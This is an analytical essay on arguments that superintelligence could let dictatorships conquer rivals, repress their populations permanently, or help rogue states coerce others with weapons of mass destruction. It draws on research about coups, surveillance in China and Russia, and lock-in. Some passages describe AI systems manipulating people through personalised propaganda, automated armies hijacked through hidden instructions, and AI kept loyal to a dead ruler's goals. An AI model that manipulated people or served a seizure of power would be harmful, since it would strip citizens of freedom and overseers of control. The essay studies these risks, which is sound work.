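# Superintelligence as a tool for authoritarian conquest and for rogue-state coercion: the argument and its assumptions

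## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task and can run in many copies at once. People who write about its dangers often worry that it would escape human control. Another worry is that it would do what its owner wants, and that the owner would be a dictatorship or a small hostile state. A dictatorship might use it to conquer other countries and to rule its own people without fear of revolt. A small hostile state might use it to develop weapons of mass destruction, then threaten to use them unless its demands are met.

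Leopold Aschenbrenner presented the two possibilities together in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on how to control very capable AI systems. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside the 165-page series. He therefore wrote with both inside knowledge and a financial stake in the forecast.

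"Authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest, and to enforce total control internally," Aschenbrenner wrote, while rogue states could use it "to threaten annihilation". An authoritarian government is one whose leaders cannot be removed by free elections or independent courts, and he mainly has China's in mind. China is strong and competes near the front of AI, and it would win by being ahead in AI. His rogue states, North Korea and Iran, are too weak to rule the world, but a single weapon terrible enough to make others give in would be enough for coercion. The two threats work so differently that evidence against one may not count against the other.

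### The authoritarian branch

Much of the argument depends on how fast AI improves. In an earlier chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how much thinking a large stock of AI chips could do once AI matches human researchers. He assumes tens of millions of chips by 2027, a price of one dollar per chip per hour, and 33,000 tokens for a dollar (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). That comes to roughly a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 in an hour, so the chips could do the work of some 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips are used for experiments. If these artificial researchers worked on AI, they might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year. Aschenbrenner concedes that they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas, so he expects a millionfold increase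 in research effort to speed up progress only about tenfold, which is still enough for his argument.

If a decade of progress can happen in a year, a country whose AI is slightly ahead of its rivals' can gain a large technological advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if the transition is fast enough. The leading country would then have what other writers call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could dominate all its rivals even if they combined.

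A separate claim is that superintelligence could give a dictator total internal control, meaning the ability to detect and stop any opposition inside the country before it can act. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of police robots, and AI systems loyal to the dictator that check each citizen for dissent with the help of near-perfect lie detection. He puts the most weight on the replacement of human soldiers and police officers, because people can refuse an order or join a coup, and a robot force "programmed to be perfectly obedient" would do neither. He observes that no past dictatorship was permanent, but this one might be. This condition is called lock-in, and it means that nobody can any longer remove the regime or change its values.

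Written out as a chain, the case for conquest has six conditions:

1. Somebody builds superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects it by about the end of the decade.
2. The regime has it, with a sufficient lead. China could get there, in his account, by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and stealing the algorithms, or by stealing a finished model and improving on it with less caution.
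3. The systems obey the regime's leaders, in the laboratory as well as in the army and the police.
4. Intelligence turns into force. Somebody has to make the drones, interceptors and robots that the AI designs, in large numbers, and they have to work outside the laboratory.
5. Rivals cannot stop it, whether with their own AI, by sabotage, by alliance or by the threat of nuclear retaliation.
6. The regime wants to use what it has. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the intentions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and allows that it might leave other countries alone. He argues from the record of dictators.

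The conquest happens only if all of these conditions hold. A regime with a long lead cannot use its systems as an army if they disobey. Perfectly obedient systems do not help a government whose factories cannot build the weapons, and good weapons are of limited use against a rival that can still respond with a nuclear strike. A regime with every advantage would still not conquer anyone if it had no wish to expand.

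If, for illustration, each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. At 95 per cent each it is 74 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is under 2 per cent. The conditions are also correlated, since a longer lead leaves rivals weaker, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one in isolation and multiply the results. Even a one-in-fifty chance of a permanent world dictatorship would be worth considerable effort to avoid.

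Aschenbrenner's chapter treats obedience more briefly than the argument's other conditions. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly defines it in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Neither definition specifies whose intentions count, so a system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned in this technical sense.

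In *Superalignment*, the chapter just before the one on the free world, Aschenbrenner draws the same distinction between the ability to steer a model and the choice of what to steer it towards. But he also calls reliable control of AI much smarter than people an "unsolved technical problem". Today's main method relies on human raters who reward good behaviour and penalise bad, and it breaks down when the raters can no longer tell which is which. In his example, a rater would not know whether a million lines of code in a programming language invented by the AI hid a security flaw. He is optimistic that researchers will find a successor to this method. Even so, the dictator's perfectly obedient army depends on a solution that, by his own account, nobody has yet.

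### The rogue-state branch

"Rogue state" is a mostly American label for a hostile state, outside the main alliances, that seeks weapons of mass destruction. Washington long used it for Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The Clinton administration replaced it with "states of concern" in June 2000. O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, welcomed the change, arguing that the term had never had objective criteria and that it left punishment as the only policy by implying that these countries were beyond rehabilitation. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, found the term of "dubious analytical utility". Litwak (2001), in *'Rogue' Labels Put U.S. in Straightjacket*, pointed out that it also had no standing in international law. American officials applied it selectively. Syria, for example, also had weapons of mass destruction but was not among the core members. Litwak had earlier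 reported in *Rogue States and U.S. Foreign Policy* that the main American allies rejected the policy based on the label.

The label "rogue" matters because anyone who applies it to a state has already partly assumed that the state would threaten mass death if it could. Anyone making the argument still has to establish whether a particular government would gain by such a threat, and whether that government would believe it would gain.

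Such a state would usually get the AI by stealing its model weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, glossary). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable chips without paying to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a state could get these open-weight models without theft.

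This branch has five conditions:

1. The means of mass death become cheap. Aschenbrenner thinks that technology has steadily lowered the price of destruction and that superintelligence would lower it much further, perhaps to the point where terrorist groups could afford a new biological weapon.
2. The state gets the AI, by theft, by download or by its own efforts.
3. It can build a weapon and deliver it. Aschenbrenner suspects that North Korea's biological weapons programme lacks scientific talent above all, which AI could supply.
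4. The governments under threat believe the threat.
5. They can neither defend themselves nor destroy the weapon first.

Coercion also fails if any one of its conditions fails. Stolen weights are useless to a state that lacks the chips to run them, or whose copy of the system will not work for its new owner. A recipe for a virus is useless without the people and equipment to produce it. If the intended victims already have a vaccine, or know where the laboratory is and can bomb it, the state has little to bargain with. The condition that victims believe the threat is a bit different, because a state that nobody believes might use the weapon anyway. That would be a catastrophe, perhaps a worse one, but the state would not have got what it asked for, because coercion works only if the victim gives in before the weapon is used.

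Aschenbrenner focuses almost entirely on the low cost of the weapons and the theft of the model weights. He asks what "unholy new concoctions" North Korea would use to hold other countries hostage, but he doesn't discuss what it would demand, why anyone would believe its threats, or what would stop it from making a second demand.

The two branches are also in some tension. The argument assumes that a couple of years' lead is enough for an authoritarian state to disarm even a nuclear power, but also that a rogue state far behind can still terrify the leading countries. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might produce impenetrable missile defences, in which case a North Korean missile would not threaten a country that had them. Both assumptions can be true if some weapons are much easier to make than to stop (an engineered virus is the obvious candidate), if the threat comes before the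 defences are ready, or if the victim is a third country without them. Anyone who asserts both should say which weapons and which victims they mean.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on his personal blog on 26 January 2026. The seizure of power is one of five dangers the 20,000-word essay (Fortune, 2026) discusses. Amodei also has commercial interests. Some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

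Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a somewhat lower bar than Aschenbrenner's, whose superintelligent systems would write code that no human could understand even after decades of explanation, so the condition that somebody builds such a system is easier to meet.

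He then names the four tools that worry him most in the hands of a state trying to seize or keep power. The first is fully autonomous weapons. A swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by AI and all coordinated by a stronger AI, might defeat any army in the world and could also follow every citizen around. The second is surveillance. Powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so.

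The remaining two tools are propaganda and strategic advice. An AI agent that had dealt with someone for years could use what it had learned to shape that person's opinions, and Amodei thinks this might amount to brainwashing many people, possibly most. Strategic advice would come from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century German chancellor, which would counsel the leader on diplomacy, war, the economy and how best to use the other three tools. Amodei thus explains more specifically than Aschenbrenner how intelligence could be turned into force. Drones would replace soldiers, software would replace informers, and propaganda, if it worked, would leave fewer people to coerce. Amodei adds that some of these tools have legitimate uses in defence, and cites the use of drones in defending Ukraine.

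He fears a wider range of actors than Aschenbrenner does. The CCP comes first on his list, followed by democracies that compete in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. His reason is that AI tools need very few people to operate them. With too few "fingers on the button", as he puts it, a handful of officials in a democracy could get around safeguards that now depend on many people's cooperation. Aschenbrenner partly recognises this risk, writing in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that whoever controls superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government. But he gives it much less weight, and concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead.

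Amodei says little about rogue states. He treats mass destruction mainly as something that lone individuals and small groups might do, and explains why in a footnote. The strongest actors are the main concern when it comes to seizing power, because whoever seizes it must overcome everyone else. Causing destruction requires only a weapon that is harder to stop than to use, so there the main concern is the most numerous actors, which are small. A weak state that extorts concessions fits neither group well. Amodei also remarks that North Korea has no significant AI industry. His closest scenario to Aschenbrenner's is one in which a government seizes the foreign-owned data centres on its soil and runs the AI for its own ends.

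Amodei is also more open than Aschenbrenner about assuming that the AI will obey, and less sure of the rest of the argument. He first discusses the danger that AI acts on its own, then asks the reader to suppose that problem solved before he turns to misuse. Aschenbrenner writes that a war between a country with superintelligence and one without would be "no contest", even against nuclear weapons. Amodei says only that he is not totally sure the nuclear deterrent would hold, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it. This weaker claim is harder to refute, because showing that conquest is unlikely would not disprove it.

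Finally, Amodei treats repression at home as a separate question from victory abroad. Several powers might each have powerful AI and hold one another in check, as the three blocs do in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each could still repress its own population, which would have no such AI to defend itself with. If that is right, a regime that wants only total control at home needs no lead over other countries, and it hardly matters whether they could defeat it in a war. It needs powerful AI that obeys it and enough cameras, robots and computing power to cover its own territory.

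## How do dictatorships end, and could AI prevent it?

Aschenbrenner suggests that a dictatorship guarded by robots could be permanent. Whether it could depends on what has ended dictatorships so far. Most dictators who lost power against their will lost it to people close to them. But some dictatorships ended for reasons that had little to do with disloyal guards, and it is less obvious that an obedient army would have saved them. To consider the argument in its strongest form, we assume for now that the AI does whatever the ruler wants.

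### How autocrats have fallen

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, so most of the leaders in it did not want to leave. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

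| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His 205 coups include both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the ousting of Ghana's president by officers in 1966. Public revolt or pressure accounts for only about a fifth of all the removals in his data.

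Coups have become rarer since the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and looked at every kind of exit, including elections and deaths in office. In the 1960s and 1970s, military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office. In the last decade of the data, coups removed fewer than a tenth. The share who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War, and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab Spring. Part of the reason is that military regimes, which change leaders mainly by coup, fell from 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10 per cent by the time Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote.

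Svolik's 68 per cent therefore probably overstates the threat that generals pose to a dictator today. The growing share of revolts is harder to interpret, because these figures are shares of all exits, not yearly risks. If coups become rarer and nothing else changes, the share of every other kind of exit rises.

A regime can survive the fall of its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled a dataset of regime breakdowns and found that researchers who count leadership changes instead underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, only 20 per cent of autocrats' exits between 1950 and 2012 led to democracy. The figure was 45 per cent after a revolt and 10 per cent after a successful coup. Since a coup usually replaces one autocrat with another, AI that prevented coups would help individual dictators stay in power more than it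 would help dictatorship survive.

### Why rulers need people

A dictator needs other people to guard the palace, collect taxes, run the ministries and, if necessary, shoot at crowds. In Svolik's account, the ruler shares power with a coalition of allies such as generals and party officials, and no court can enforce the bargain between them. If the ruler takes more than his share, the allies' only effective protection is the threat to replace him. A force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to depose him, and weakening it may leave him unprotected.

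*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to states in general. Governments have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Those people can refuse orders, overthrow the government, or stand aside while others overthrow it. A government therefore has to be careful how much it harms the part of the population it recruits them from.

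Some historical evidence supports the idea that rulers share power when they need people. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why elites agreed to democracy. Rulers needed mass armies and found them easier to raise if they extended political rights to the soldiers, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Rulers also needed taxes to pay for those wars, and the owners of industry needed educated workers. Von Knebel finds less evidence that elites gave way because they feared an armed public. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and it still took NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Qaddafi.

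If rulers make concessions mainly because they need people to fight and work for them, a ruler whose machines do both has little reason to make any. Oil states are a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government which lives on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and can use the money to keep elites and the military loyal. Such a government still needs soldiers and has to pay for their loyalty, whereas a ruler with an AI army could do without them.

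### What an obedient army would change

The biggest change would be to coups. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a dictator whose AI performed the key functions of the state would no longer need a coalition of supporters, and von Knebel also expects coups to become less likely. An AI civil service would reduce the risk further, since officials could no longer obstruct the ruler or build a following of their own. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that automated armies could make coups more likely, because someone might take one over with a cyberattack or with instructions hidden in its software. The assumption of obedience rules out such takeovers, since they would be failures of control over the systems.

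A ruler who planned to replace his army with obedient machines would still be vulnerable to a coup until they were ready. Generals who can see that robots will replace them have a reason to act while they still command troops, though they might not act in time. Svolik explains that a ruler's allies often fail to stop him from accumulating power because they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed and they hesitate each time he takes a little more. A ruler who automated the army one unit at a time might benefit from the same hesitation.

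Even without AI, a few dictators have eliminated the threat posed by their own allies. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and they tend to stay in power for a long time, as Fidel Castro did in Cuba for half a century. How their rule ended is probably the best guide to what a ruler guarded by robots would still have to fear. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign army, Qaddafi fell to an uprising helped by NATO, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke, so none of the three lost power to his inner circle.

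An army of obedient robots would also change what happens in a revolt, because it would keep shooting when human soldiers refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu faced a crowd of roughly 100,000 people in Bucharest. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. The protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a summary military trial a firing squad shot him and his wife.

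Replacing security forces with machines would matter most for peaceful protest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research which found that non-violent movements are more likely to succeed, partly because they attract many kinds of people and lead members of the elite and the security forces to change sides. In Egypt and Tunisia, according to some scholars, relatively professional armies resisted calls for a brutal crackdown in 2011. In Syria, the largely clan-based security services defended the regime, and rebels did not drive out Bashar al-Assad until December 2024. A movement facing machines would have nobody to win over. Strikes could still put pressure on the regime, but only while it needed the strikers' work. A regime that could detect dissent early enough might prevent mass protests from forming.

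Even an army that obeys every order can lose a war to another country. Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 leaders in Svolik's data, but it ended Nazi Germany after less than thirteen years. If rival countries have comparable AI, an automated army does not make a dictator any safer from them than his human army did.

### What the machines can do now

No government has an army or police force of this kind yet. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones that can strike targets independently have been used a few times in conflict zones, but not widely. Police robots are further behind. Police have long used robots for jobs like bomb disposal, but an officer controls them remotely. To replace the officer, a robot would have to search a flat, arrest someone who struggles, and tell a rioter from a bystander,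 and no government has shown a robot force that can do this.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large state. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the best humanoid robots cost about $100,000 in 2025, and that a robot could work about five times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. At those figures, 200,000 robots could supply the working hours of a million police officers for about $20 billion, excluding electricity and repairs. This comparison applies only once a robot can do a police officer's job.

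International law is not an obstacle either. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can therefore block an agreement, including any whose government wants such weapons for its own protection.

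Even a strict agreement under this convention would leave a large gap. The convention covers armed conflict, and its amended first article excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used armed robots against demonstrators could argue that the rules did not apply.

### How much longer would a ruler last?

Suppose a ruler has a 6 per cent chance of losing power each year, made up of 4 percentage points from insiders, 1 from revolt and 1 from everything else. The proportions roughly follow Svolik's data, but the total is invented for illustration. If the risk stays constant, the ruler can expect to last 1 ÷ 0.06 years, or about 17. Removing the risk from insiders raises expected tenure to 50 years, and removing the risk from revolt as well raises it to 100.

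This is a large gain, but it is far from permanence. If a perfectly loyal army still leaves a risk of 1 per cent a year, the regime has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require reducing the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent, a fourteenth of that level, and true permanence would require reducing it to zero.

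The example understates the risk that ageing poses to a ruler. In rich countries a man of 80 has about a 5 per cent chance of dying within the year, so no one could keep the remaining risk at 1 per cent for a century. The figure of 100 years makes more sense for a regime. But most coups leave a dictatorship in place, so insiders would account for less than 4 points of a regime's annual risk, and removing that risk would extend its expected life by less.

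The remaining risk might also grow once the others are gone. Svolik mentions that historians distinguish the Mao Zedong who listened to interests within the system before 1958 from the later Mao, who overrode them. The Great Leap Forward began that year and ended in famine. If nobody can remove a ruler, nobody can restrain him, and he may be more likely to start a war that he loses. But good strategic advice from the AI might prevent such mistakes, if he listened to it. It is hard to know which effect would be larger.

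### Could a regime last for ever?

In extracts from *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that Econlib (2005) published in advance, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by accident. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people live relatively normal lives after Mao died. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity". A regime can last if each new generation of leaders is as ruthless as the one before.

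He thinks a totalitarian state with freer neighbours must either expose its future leaders to the outside world, where what they see demoralises them, or fall dangerously behind. He therefore worries most about technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, and about movement towards a world government, which would have no freer neighbours.

The Soviet record supports part of this. The struggle to succeed Stalin ended after nine months with the arrest and execution of Lavrenty Beria, the chief of the secret police. Yet Beria was perhaps the leading advocate of reform after Stalin's death, according to Inside Story's account of a book by the historian Sheila Fitzpatrick. Khrushchev began his own reform campaign in 1956, and the system outlived Stalin by decades, changing course more than once. A reader on Econlib asked Caplan why successors so often stopped being ruthless if ruthlessness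 would have kept them in power. Contact with the West is one answer, but Beria's case suggests that people at the top of a regime may also have their own reasons for wanting to change it.

North Korea is a useful comparison because the Kim family has held power for more than 75 years, through two successions, without AI. It has done so by keeping out most foreign influence. That isolation has left the country far behind South Korea, as we would expect from Caplan's argument.

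Advanced AI might allow a dictatorship to outlast its dictator. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes an AI with full control of the army and the surveillance system that continues to pursue a ruler's goals after his death. It recommends *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the most extensive discussion of whether this is feasible. They argue that it would be technically possible for AI-run institutions to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

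People forget, age and change their minds, but a computer can store a set of goals as digital data in many places, compare the copies regularly and overwrite any that have changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They compare this with scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and states survive for centuries. Later readers have often reinterpreted those texts, but copying a model would preserve the interpreter as well as the goals, which makes the case for lock-in stronger than the comparison suggests.

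Even people who take this possibility seriously think it unlikely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1 per cent, assuming only a 5 per cent chance that a dictator who had the means and tried would succeed. It also reports Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about half a per cent per century, which is not far from 80,000 Hours' own estimate. Both figures are guesses, as 80,000 Hours admits about its own.

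One reason to doubt that AI could make a dictatorship permanent is that an obedient AI would not, by itself, keep the regime the same. If it obeys the current ruler, and he is a reformer like Khrushchev, it will help him reform the regime. It might even make reform easier, because there would be no generals or party officials to resist. To make the regime permanent, the founder would have to instruct the AI to disobey any later ruler who departs from the founder's goals. He would probably want to stay free to change his mind, so he might have the instruction take effect only when he dies. But then he could never see how it worked, and his heirs would have a strong reason to persuade him not to give it.

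If the founder leaves power to a person instead, obedient machines could make the succession smoother. Hafez al-Assad, Syria's ruler, had groomed his eldest son, Basil, to succeed him, but Basil died in 1994. The family recalled his younger brother Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and Hafez spent his last years eliminating potential challengers. With a fully automated army, Hafez might only have needed to order the machines to obey Bashar after him.

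But a disputed succession could be much worse. Suppose two heirs each control half of the automated forces. Human officers might end the conflict early by refusing to fight their former comrades or by joining the side that seemed likely to win. Obedient machines would fight until one heir gave up or had nothing left to fight with. The winner might then be as secure as the founder was, but the war would give other countries, and perhaps the population, a chance to intervene.

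A regime that never changed its AI model would also eventually fall behind rival countries, which would continue to improve theirs. If it built a better model, it would have to make sure that the new one had exactly the same loyalties. This is much the same dilemma that Caplan described, with new AI models in place of human heirs, and it goes away only if the regime has no serious rivals left. MacAskill and Moorhouse are likewise describing a world without competing states when they suggest that a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time.

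## Can AI surveillance and propaganda give a government total control?

Even an army that obeys every order has to know whom to arrest. The regime would have to use surveillance to find its opponents before they acted, and propaganda might reduce their number.

AI-run repression has four steps. The government collects data, links it to particular people, judges which of them are disloyal, and acts on that judgement. China and Russia already do some of each, but collecting data is much further along than judging loyalty.

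### From the camera to the arrest

Collecting data takes sensors, access to communications, and people who report what the sensors miss. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) covers recent Chinese patents for systems that predict unrest from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, phone locations and social media posts. Many of these systems also depend on "grid workers", whom local authorities pay to watch an assigned neighbourhood and report incidents through an app.

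The collection extends abroad. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that operators it suspected of working in line with the Chinese government had used its Claude models to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the operators gathered birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, and monitored platforms including WeChat and Facebook.

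The police also need to know whose data they have. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reported that people in China must use their national identity documents to buy anything from a SIM card to a ticket for stand-up comedy. Many records therefore come with a name attached. Getting police forces to share those records has been harder. A major effort to merge the provincial databases, which the newsletter writer netaskari dates to 2017 in *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, seems unfinished. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, find that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They call the use of AI "a workaround, not a restructuring" and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities.

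Judging loyalty is the least developed step. In Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, police feed biometric, medical, location and phone data into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Yet *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites investigations which found that simple rules, not machine learning, determined whom the police detained. A university in Chongqing has proposed a similarly crude system for scoring petitioners, people who seek redress from officials. It would rate them as high risk for posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, going without steady work for over a year, or staying indoors for a week. China Media Project leaves open whether police will ever fully deploy such inventions.

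Judging a post is easier than judging a person, and AI now does much of China's online censorship. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe systems that scan huge amounts of material and delete banned content within seconds. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement, but expected that need to shrink. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) lists "no human in the loop" among the features that AI surveillance and censorship systems share. The Chinese evidence doesn't fit that description very well, because grid workers supply much of the data and human reviewers check some of the output.

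Russia is a clear example of the last step. Moscow's Sfera system lets passengers pay for the metro with their faces, and it also draws on passport and public-service databases. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting, according to reports that Sania and colleagues cite. Some people who had protested before said that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, though they had not yet done anything. These arrests still require police officers. Lian argues in the *Journal of Democracy*'s October 2026 issue that "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's henchmen can shirk or disobey. Obedient robots would remove that problem, but they would also carry out every mistaken judgement.

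### How much of this needs advanced AI?

Sania and colleagues compared the Xinjiang and Moscow systems with four from democracies: American licence-plate cameras, British facial-recognition vans, a Dutch detector of welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these features to vary with the type of regime. The shared features included merged databases, administrative records that police repurpose, legal exemptions, and human checks that operators skip, none of which requires a highly capable model.

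The study covered only systems with enough public documentation in English, and only features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. It is therefore good evidence that crude AI is enough for serious repression, but it doesn't show how much a better model would add. Crude rules were enough in Xinjiang because the government was willing to detain enormous numbers of people. They would be much less useful to a government that wanted to find the few real organisers and needed everyone else to keep working.

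### The labour it saves

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had to do this work almost entirely with people. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of roughly 16.4 million. That is one staff member for every 180 inhabitants and one informer for every 87. At the same ratios, China would need nearly 8 million staff and 16 million informers.

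If AI read 10,000 words a day from each of China's 1.4 billion people, written or spoken near a microphone, it would process around 19 trillion tokens a day. At the price Aschenbrenner assumes for his 2027 systems, 33,000 tokens for a dollar, this would cost about $570 million a day, or $200 billion a year. But a government wouldn't need its best model to read everything. If a cheap filter first discarded 99 per cent of the material, running the best model on the rest would cost about $2 billion a year. This estimate is rough and leaves out the cost of the microphones, but it suggests that the cost of reading would not stop a large state.

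The party can now watch more people in more detail and "with less effort", according to Nathan Attrill, one of Ryan's co-authors, in a story carried by the American broadcaster KION. AI labour may also encourage governments to write laws they could not otherwise enforce. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in effect since the middle of 2026, forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad.

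AI would not replace everything the informers did. They joined opposition groups, befriended the members and turned them against one another. An AI agent could pose as a sympathiser online, but it could not yet meet the members in person. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that party control in China still rests on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. They think AI may help aspiring autocracies more than established ones, because a government without such a human network can now buy a partial substitute.

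The Stasi knew a great deal about the discontent of 1989, so a lack of information was not the main reason it failed. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces held back. A month later the Berlin Wall was open.

### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

The best evidence comes from China before chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In about 28,000 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

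Police buy more AI where they already face unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. A prefecture whose unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread in the data) bought about 0.2 standard deviations more police AI in the next quarter. The researchers therefore used the weather, because on days with unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help predict whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. They tested whether weather that usually favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI.

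An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more, although cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no comparable effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

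Unlike the weather, purchases of AI are not random, so some other difference between prefectures could explain part of the result. The main estimate is also imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it becomes stronger once the researchers adjust for population. They caution against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, at least "yet". Even if the estimate is right, AI only halved the effect of the weather, which is far short of total control.

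Carrozza and colleagues argue the opposite, citing the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests. Its count has kept rising as surveillance has deepened. The two findings are compatible, since protest might have risen faster without the technology. Many of the protests are also about unpaid wages, land seizures and local corruption, which the party may be able to tolerate. The rising count is strong evidence against total control but weak evidence that the regime is in danger.

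In the two years after an AI company won its first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half. Beraja and colleagues found that such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Local repression in China thus helps pay for tools that other governments can buy.

### The calibration dilemma

Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which the police act. A high threshold misses real threats, but lowering it to catch them also catches more innocent people, who may become opponents as a result. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that better engineering cannot remove it.

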